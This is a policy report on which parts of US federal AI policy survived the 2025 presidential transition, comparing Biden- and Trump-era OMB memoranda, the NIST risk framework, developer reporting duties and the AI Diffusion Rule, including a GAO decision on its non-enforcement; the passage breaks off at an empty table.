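# What survived the 2025 transition: the durability of US AI policy made by the executive branch

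## What AI policy had the executive branch made by January 2025, and how could it be undone?

Most US federal policy on artificial intelligence has come from the executive branch, which consists of the president and the departments and agencies that answer to the president. Congress passed a handful of AI laws between 2020 and 2022, but these largely instructed agencies about their own work and left the substance to officials. By January 2025 those officials had written rules for the government's own use and purchase of AI, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, a plan to require developers of powerful models to report to the government, and worldwide export controls on advanced AI chips. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president on 20 January 2025 and could change almost all of this without a vote in Congress. How quickly he could change each policy depended on its legal form.

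### Four forms, and how each one ends

An executive order is a signed directive from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, traces the authority for such orders to either Article II of the Constitution or a statute that gives the president some power. A valid order has the force of law, but it mostly governs officials and agencies and usually affects private people only indirectly. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it, or a president revokes it by signing another order, which requires no waiting period.

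The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of presidents repeatedly reversing each other's orders. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order ten months later, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with several orders imposing sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to lift those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute. Congress rarely repeals orders, since a president who supports an order can veto the repeal. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

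A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ranks one level lower and directly binds only federal agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, states that it covers only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. It would affect software companies mainly when they sell to the government. OMB can replace such a memorandum within weeks. Congress required OMB to publish a draft of its first memorandum on agency AI for public comment, but did not require this for later updates.

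Agency regulations apply directly to private companies, and they are harder to remove. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* explains that an agency has to go through rulemaking again to repeal a final rule. It must publish a proposal, take and consider comments, publish a final rule and, in most cases, wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. The president cannot easily skip these steps. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs rulemaking, does not cover the president's own acts. But the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) explains that agencies carrying out a president's order will usually still have to follow the Act.

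Congress can undo a rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both houses use a fast procedure to pass a resolution disapproving it. Once the president signs the resolution, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". Unfinished rules have much less protection, and a new president can halt most of them on the first day. Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all told agencies to hold back pending rules within days of taking office.

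Export controls are an exception to most of this. The U.S. Code exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, can therefore issue a rule without waiting for comments, and can withdraw one in the same way. BIS must still publish its rules and repeals in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, because the exemption does not cover section 552 of the Act. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when the agency issues it, with comments afterwards. The rule set licensing terms for advanced AI chips and for the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of some AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it took effect on 13 January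 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

The main voluntary standard for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, released in January 2023. NIST can revise it without rulemaking. But other bodies can copy a voluntary standard into binding documents, and revising the standard does not change those copies. Biden, for example, ordered OMB to draw up mandatory safeguards for agencies, some of them derived from the framework.

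### Permission and duty

A statute can permit an agency to act or require it to act, usually by using "may" or "shall". The section of the U.S. Code on AI standards uses both. Under that section, the director of NIST "may" support research on measuring trustworthy AI and set up testbeds, but "shall work to develop, and periodically update" the risk framework. The director can therefore legally drop the testbeds but not abandon the framework.

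Congress put OMB under a similar duty. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the OMB director to issue a memorandum to agency heads on the use and purchase of AI, and to update it every two years for ten years. A new director may therefore rewrite M-24-10 completely but may not leave agencies without a memorandum. The Act also lists what the memorandum must cover, including best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, but in terms so general that two administrations could comply with very different texts. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also requires OMB to develop a means of ensuring that AI contracts address privacy and civil rights, and to make agencies other than the Defense Department keep public inventories of their AI uses. Both of these requirements expire after about five years.

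A statutory duty does not guarantee prompt action. The 2020 Act gave OMB 270 days to issue its memorandum, a deadline that passed in September 2021. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and the final text on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late. Biden's executive order had separately given OMB 150 days to issue the same guidance, and OMB met that deadline to the day. The order seems to have prompted OMB to write the memorandum that the statute already required.

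The Biden administration chose to use its powers under the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defense, for the developer reporting plan, and its powers under the Export Controls Act of 2018 for the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither law required these measures, so a successor could drop them without breaching either law.

### Biden's order of October 2023

Much of this activity ran through *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It sets out eight principles, on matters such as safety, competition, workers, civil rights and privacy, and then assigns tasks with deadlines. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Biden told NIST to supplement its risk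 framework with a companion document on generative AI, which produces text or images. He told OMB to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to have each agency appoint a chief AI officer. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report on how they train, secure and test the most powerful models.

By January 2025 agencies had finished most of the tasks in Biden's AI order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that repeal of the order in itself had "little substantive impact". That is fair for the reports and guidance, which were already out, but less fair for the regulations. BIS had proposed a reporting rule for developers in September 2024, and the Commerce Department had earlier proposed one for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. Neither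 was final when Biden left office, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* points out.

### From revocation to review

Trump revoked the order on his first day through item (ggg) of *Executive Order 14148* (2025), a single line in a long list that also covered climate, immigration and public health. A later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, put the total at 78 orders and memoranda. Trump also froze pending regulations on his first day, which stopped both of the unfinished AI rules. The list left out some of Biden's AI policy. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that Biden's January 2025 orders on AI data centers and on cybersecurity were still intact.

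On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything inconsistent with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind what the advisers found, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion on purchasing, M-24-18. The advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

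The operative sections of Trump's order only set up a process for finding policies to revoke, although its opening paragraph says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". Trump needed this process because revoking Biden's order had not cancelled what agencies produced under it. An executive order of this kind instructs agencies, which respond by issuing their own documents, often under powers from Congress. If a president withdraws the instruction, agencies lose their reason to continue the work, but the documents they have already issued stay in force until someone with the authority to withdraw them does so. M-24-10 rested on two statutes as well as on Biden's order. The NIST framework did not depend on the order, which came nine months later. The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST office for testing advanced models, opened around the same time as the order but under older Commerce Department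 powers, so it too outlasted the revocation.

Presidents have long acted on this understanding. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also told OMB and the agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them. On 20 January 2025, Trump similarly told the heads of two White House policy councils to review actions taken under all the orders he had just revoked.

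Still, revocation can have effects well before any formal repeal, because an office can stay legally open while its staff wait for instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expected career staff to stop new work under a repealed order and resume normal operations only after the new administration reaffirmed a program. It thought finished one-off projects would probably last, but guidelines, continuing programs and regulations were more vulnerable.

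### What counts as survival

This report therefore distinguishes three kinds of survival. *Formal survival* means that the original document is still legally in force, as M-24-10 was on 24 January 2025, four days after Biden's order was revoked. *Survival of content* means that the requirements continue, in either the original document or its replacement. For example, Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory review kept many of the basic features of Reagan's. *Survival in practice* means that agencies or companies do what the requirements call for, as when an agency posts its yearly inventory of AI uses.

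A policy can have one of these without the others. Obama signed an order in his first week in office meant to begin closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The Congressional Research Service observed that the facility was still open in July 2024.

On the day Trump took office, the main pieces of executive AI policy had these forms and foundations:

| Policy | Form | Date | Legal basis |
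|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB memorandum | 28 March 2024 | AI in Government Act and Advancing American AI Act (duties); Executive Order 14110 |
| M-24-18, on agencies' purchase of AI | OMB memorandum | October 2024 | Advancing American AI Act (duty, ending December 2027); Executive Order 14110 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary NIST standard | January 2023 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (duty) |
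| Reporting by developers of powerful models | Part of Executive Order 14110, plus a proposed BIS regulation | October 2023; proposal September 2024 | Defense Production Act (permission) |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule from BIS | In effect from 13 January 2025; compliance due 15 May 2025 | Export Controls Act of 2018 (permission) |

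## Which requirements and standards were kept?

OMB replaced both of Biden's AI memoranda on 3 April 2025 but kept much of their content. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced M-24-10, which covered agencies' own use of AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) replaced M-24-18, which covered purchasing.

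Accounts differ on how much the change matters. The White House announced that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", according to the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*. A month later, the think tank Brookings argued nearly the opposite in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), calling the continuity "more striking than the change". It said OMB could have dismantled Biden's arrangements but chose to reinforce them. It traced the common ground to Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, which Trump signed in 2020.

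### Offices, inventories and safeguards

Every agency must still have a chief AI officer, and each of the roughly two dozen largest agencies must have an AI governance board chaired by its deputy secretary. Agencies must still test and assess AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and stop using it if it does not comply. Both administrations exempted intelligence agencies from these safeguards and left national security systems to other policies.

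The table compares the main provisions. Its last column shows whether the AI in Government Act of 2020 or the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires each one.

| Provision | Biden memoranda (2024) | Trump memoranda (2025) | Result | Required by statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Every agency | Every agency | Kept | No |
| Governance boards | Large agencies; at least two meetings a year | Large agencies; no minimum number of meetings | Kept, looser | No |
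| Public inventories of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly | Kept | Yes, 2022 Act |
| Agency compliance plans | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 | Kept | Yes, 2020 Act |
| Impact assessments and pre-deployment testing | Mandatory for covered uses | Mandatory for covered uses | Kept | No |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides; public summary | Chief AI officer decides; public summary | Kept | No |
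| Categories of sensitive AI | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" | Merged | No |
| Elections and copying a person's likeness | On the list of presumed sensitive uses | Not on the list | Dropped | No |
| Notice of adverse decisions, opt-outs, tests for group disparities | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | None | Dropped | No |
| Exemption for small pilots | None | Available with the chief AI officer's approval | Added | No |
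| Ban on vendors training commercial AI on agency data | Recommended contract term | Expected contract term, for non-public data | Strengthened | Not in these terms |
| Vendor reports of serious AI incidents | Within 72 hours, or as severity requires | None | Dropped | No |
| Preference for American-made AI | None | Agencies to "maximize" its use | Added | No |

The waiver rules barely changed. Under both memoranda, the chief AI officer may waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate that decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must reassess it if conditions change. Young had already required agencies to publish a summary and justification of each waiver, although Brookings described public disclosure as new.

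Vought tightened a few requirements. He gave large agencies 180 days to publish an AI strategy, where Young had allowed a year. The impact assessment must now include a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. Vought loosened others. Young required a human review of each sensitive system at least once a year, while Vought requires periodic review "where feasible". Young told agencies to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI, while Vought asks agencies to give users and the public a way to submit feedback, "where appropriate".

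Merging the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories extended one protection but removed others. M-24-10 set basic practices for both categories and additional ones for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 has a single set for all high-impact AI. A chance to appeal was previously a protection for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 extends it, "when appropriate", to every high-impact system, including those that affect only safety. But it drops most of the additional protections against discrimination.

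### Deciding what counts as high-impact

The mandatory safeguards apply only to AI systems that agencies classify as high-impact. The core definition is nearly the same in both memoranda and covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Both memoranda also list uses that agencies must presume to be covered.

The 2025 list is shorter. It omits elections, the copying of a person's likeness or voice, emotion detection, student monitoring, and decisions about adoption and child protection. These uses are no longer presumed to be high-impact, but an agency may still have to conclude that one is, because the list is not exhaustive and the general definition covers, for example, access to education.

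OMB also narrowed the presumption for the uses that remain. It applied under M-24-10 to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, but under M-25-21 it applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area without being high-impact. An agency that uses AI to rank cases for a human decision-maker can therefore argue that the ranking is only one input.

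Officials below the chief AI officer can now exempt a listed use. Young allowed only the chief AI officer to do so, based on a documented risk assessment, and required a report to OMB within 30 days. Vought lets "an appropriate agency official" make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB can ask to see the determination, the agency must publish a summary, and the chief AI officer can overrule it at any time. Vought also encourages agencies to give decisions about risk to the officials responsible for a program's results, who know the system best but also have the most to lose if it has to stop.

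### One benefits decision under both memoranda

Suppose an agency uses AI to score applications for a federal benefit, and a caseworker who sees the score makes the final decision.

M-24-10 listed eligibility for critical government services among the uses of AI it presumed to be rights-impacting. The score would probably influence the caseworker significantly, so the presumption would apply unless the chief AI officer granted an exemption. The agency would have to assess the system's likely benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and train the caseworkers. It would also have to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the system for decisions. If the AI led to a denial, the agency would have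 to notify the applicant and, where practicable, offer human reconsideration. Where practicable, applicants could also opt out in favor of a human alternative, although the chief AI officer could waive this requirement if it caused undue hardship.

M-25-21 still lists decisions on requests for critical federal benefits among the uses of AI presumed to be high-impact. An agency whose caseworkers use an AI score would first determine whether the score is a principal basis for their decisions. If a program official concluded and documented that it was not, none of the mandatory safeguards would apply.

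If the system stayed in the high-impact category, the agency would still have to test it, complete an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitor it, train staff and provide human oversight. The assessment would have to describe any data about legally protected groups and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. The agency would not have to compare the system's accuracy across those groups. An applicant would have access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate", but would have no right under the memorandum to opt out or to learn that AI had contributed to the denial. Other laws may require the agency to explain its decision. Without an explanation, an applicant could easily miss a reason to appeal.

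In this example, Brookings's account of continuity matches most of what the agency would do internally, but it matches what the applicant would receive less closely.

### Buying AI

M-24-18 was in effect only briefly. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) is dated 24 September 2024, although OMB released it in October. Agencies had until 1 December to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For other AI contracts, the memorandum applied to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after its date. OMB rescinded it 11 days later, on 3 April. M-25-22 also had a 180-day delay, so under their terms neither memorandum covered ordinary AI solicitations issued between 3 April and 30 September 2025.

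The two texts share much of their approach to purchasing. Both tell agencies to involve privacy and other specialists early, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and test AI with data that the vendor cannot see. M-24-18 had already recommended that contracts permanently forbid vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on agency inputs and outputs, although Brookings presented the limit on training with government data as a Trump-era addition. Vought made contract terms on the use of government data mandatory where applicable, and said agencies' processes should ensure such a ban. He limited the ban to non-public data and allowed agencies to consent to exceptions.

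M-25-22 omits M-24-18's more specific requirements for vendors. M-24-18 had directed agencies, as far as practicable, to require vendors to have a process for disclosing serious AI incidents within 72 hours or another timely period. Contracts for general-use generative AI also had to require technical markers, such as watermarks, that identified realistic images, audio and video as AI-generated.

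As Brookings pointed out, an OMB memorandum cannot bind a vendor until an agency puts its terms into a contract or a purchasing regulation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took almost 18 months to issue a general AI clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued it in the week before 6 October 2026 as a "deviation", an authorized departure from the standard purchasing rules. Some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

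### What the law required OMB to keep

Under the two Acts, OMB could not lawfully have dropped the memorandum on AI use, the public inventories or the guidance on AI contracts in April 2025. The AI in Government Act also requires agencies to submit compliance plans after each update to the memorandum.

The new administration chose to keep the other requirements, which accounts for much of the continuity that Brookings observed. Young had based the chief AI officers and governance boards on Biden's order. After Trump revoked that order, Vought kept both and based them on Trump's orders of 2020 and January 2025. He also kept the rules on impact assessments, testing, monitoring and waivers, although neither Act prescribes them.

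The 2020 Act's general wording on discrimination allowed a large change. Young responded to the Act by requiring tests for disparities between groups. Vought cited the same Act when he told agencies to mitigate "any unlawful discrimination", but left out the tests.

### What agencies have done

Agencies had 180 days, until 30 September 2025, to publish their compliance plans and strategies. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. According to these documents, agencies' progress on high-impact AI varied widely.

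The safeguards themselves were due 365 days after the date on M-25-21, on 3 April 2026. The deadline under M-24-10 had been 1 December 2024, so agencies gained 16 months. Brookings dated the release of the memoranda to 15 April 2025 and the deadline to 15 April 2026, but neither date matches the text.

When the new deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, some had reclassified uses or still had steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Those that reported meeting the requirements included the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, along with NASA, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency. These were answers to a journalist's questions, not the results of an audit. It is also hard to tell from outside whether an agency reclassified a use to correct an overcautious label or to avoid the safeguards.

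The definition of high-impact AI leaves agencies considerable room for interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, but the advice can still be consistent with the memorandum if a person makes the decision and the AI output is not a principal basis for it. Under M-24-10 an agency might have reached the same result, but its chief AI officer would first have had to complete a risk assessment and report the exemption to OMB.

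Outside reviewers have found gaps in compliance even with the requirements that stayed the same. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board, which M-25-21 had required by early July 2025. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had also criticized the agency's handling of AI.

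A statute requires AI inventories, but they are still incomplete. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. This is a serious problem for the continuity argument, because these agencies use AI in some of the government's most consequential decisions about individuals.

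There is less evidence on waivers. The National Archives allows its chief AI officer to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, but one agency's policy does not show how often agencies across the government waive safeguards.

Staffing may limit compliance as much as the wording of the requirements does, because oversight, training and periodic review all need staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The remark does not establish that the department broke the rules, since M-25-21 requires human oversight only for high-impact AI.

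Brookings published its assessment 11 months before the compliance deadline and warned that the memoranda's effect would depend on implementation. It was largely right about the offices and procedures. Critics argue that looser wording and wider discretion weaken the same safeguards. Their case is strongest on classification, because a program can now leave the high-impact category with less scrutiny, and some agencies reclassified uses around the deadline. It is hard to judge how much protection people have lost in practice without a count of those changes and the reasons for them.

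### The NIST framework

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework did not depend on Biden's order, so it needed no replacement. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: "govern" (set policies and responsibilities), "map" (identify the context and risks), "measure" (assess the risks) and "manage" (decide how to respond).

The framework lost its place in OMB's guidance. Young had encouraged agencies to draw on it for additional safeguards in M-24-10 and had referred buyers to it in M-24-18. Vought's two memoranda do not mention it. Agencies can still use it, and M-25-21 encourages them to develop their own practices, so they lost only a recommendation. Parts of the framework may also survive in M-25-21 without attribution, since Biden had wanted OMB's safeguards to draw on it.

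In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Only NIST can revise the text, and it is unclear whether NIST had published a revised version by December 2026. The deletions would leave the four functions in place but would still affect the framework's substance, since the 2023 version recommends that organizations prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks.

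## Which policies were withdrawn, and did they stay withdrawn?

The Trump administration was much less willing to continue the binding duties that the Biden administration had tried to put on private companies than its rules for agencies and voluntary standards. On its first day, it ended the duty to report on powerful AI models. It stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. The government later revived part of each policy in a different form.

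### The duty to report on powerful models

Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly capable model that could pose serious risks to national security or public health. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, measures to protect the training process and the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

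Companies had to inform the government, but they did not need its permission to train or release a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry to judge its capacity for national defense. BIS had long used the Act to survey particular industries, but critics doubted that it could support a standing duty to report safety tests.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel reports. BIS then ran a pilot survey and proposed a regulation under which companies would have reported every quarter on any qualifying training they planned for the next six months, and BIS would have followed up with questions. Trump's first-day revocation and freeze ended this work, but the Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to impose the reporting requirement again.

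### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute at NIST never had the power to compel companies to do anything. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign systems, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The office lost some of its scope but kept its central task of testing models.

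On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. In one respect this goes further than Biden's policy, which required companies to hand over the results of their own tests but did not ask them to hold a model back while officials examined it.

Mandatory disclosure did not return, however. This matters most for a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. Biden's order would have required it to disclose a large training run while still planning it, whereas Trump's lets it decline to take part, so officials may first see the model when the public does. Leading developers have their own reasons to cooperate, including federal contracts, so their participation would be weak evidence that the arrangement could work with a reluctant company.

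### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and described its aim as the "responsible diffusion" of AI and advanced chips (BIS, 2025). According to the full text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS feared that advanced models would help hostile governments and groups build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if trusted organizations used the same models under secure conditions.

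The rule required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. BIS would presume approval for the 18 closest US allies, and presume denial for Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS would presume approval for every other country until it had received 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) over the years 2025 to 2027, and presume denial after that. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The allowance was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country.

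Several exceptions eased these limits. Export Compliance Daily reported that one covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each recipient. The middle tier would still have capped large data centers in countries friendly to the United States, which was a main reason for the protests that followed.

The rule also put the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Biden's reporting duty had used the same general threshold. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS would presume that a license should be denied for any recipient without a headquarters or ultimate parent company in a top-tier country.

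### In force but not enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later (Morrison Foerster, update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

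Neither the rescission nor the replacement came for a long time. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed a rescission, but BIS did not publish one that year. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft replacement. Procedure did not cause the delay, since BIS could have removed an export rule at any point by publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

Meanwhile the rule was still formally in place. Companies could ignore it only because Commerce had promised not to enforce it, and Commerce could have withdrawn that promise.

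### GAO's decision on the announcement

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the rescission announced in May was a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). If so, Commerce had to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO's head, the Comptroller General, before it could take effect, and Congress would have a chance to disapprove it. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

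GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO in January 2026 that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it.

GAO then found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing for Congress to review. Commerce had published two versions of its press release. In one it said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce explained that it had only started the process, and GAO accepted this because it knew of no further steps Commerce had taken.

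The order not to enforce the rule was different because it had already taken effect. GAO tested the press release against the CRA's definition of a rule, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. The press release met the definition because it was an agency statement that applied to every company covered by the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned future conduct, and carried out a change of policy.

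Commerce objected that the announcement was not final either. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review a rule. GAO also found nothing provisional about the instruction, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or issued it as a draft.

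Commerce could still have avoided the CRA under one of the Act's exceptions. GAO quickly rejected the exceptions for rules about a single named party and for internal management. The main dispute was over the exception for agency procedure, which covers only procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and cited two earlier GAO decisions. In 2018 GAO had found that a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal border crossings did not have to go to Congress. In 2023 it had reached the same conclusion about ending a program that returned some migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending.

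GAO said both cases differed from Commerce's action because immigration law itself had fixed the migrants' rights and duties, which the change in enforcement did not alter. It also distinguished the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for missed student loan payments, during which borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside an entire body of licensing and reporting requirements with no end date. GAO thought this was closer to a January 2026 decision about a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to drop a requirement to report certain fees.

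It can be hard to tell enforcing a rule less from switching it off. Commerce made it easier here by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". An agency that claims such an effect cannot easily maintain that it has changed nothing of substance for outsiders.

GAO therefore concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress before it took effect. This had little practical result because GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and Trump could have vetoed a congressional resolution against the policy. In November 2026, BIS said it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

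### Could Chinese-owned companies buy chips without a license?

The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, well before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2023) tightened these controls in October 2023, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened them again. The controls continued under Trump, with amendments. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened one part by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

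Since 2023 the chip export controls had also covered companies outside China whose ultimate parent was Chinese. In 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule replaced these narrower requirements with a worldwide license requirement. When Commerce then stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear whether officials would return to the older requirements or enforce neither. On one reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Southeast Asia could now buy chips that its parent could not.

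On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that sellers needed a license to sell to any buyer whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was. The news site Tech Times reported in *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) that an 18-month gap "may have let" Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Eighteen months looks too high, since the BIS statement came little more than a year after the non-enforcement announcement.

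Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. BIS agreed in November, when it described the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies as an existing control. GAO's reasoning supports the administration on the narrow legal point, because if the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force, so was its worldwide license requirement. But Commerce had publicly told its officials not to enforce that requirement, so sellers could reasonably have been unsure what they had to do. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), described a "lack of clarity" since May 2025 about parts of the rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance. It is unknown how many chips, if any, Chinese-owned firms bought in this way.

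Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries' data centers, regardless of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), another interim final rule, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and set up new controls when it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule.

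According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule, and the parts it kept are a major development. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), itemizes the deletions. The table shows the main changes.

| Provision | What it does or did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
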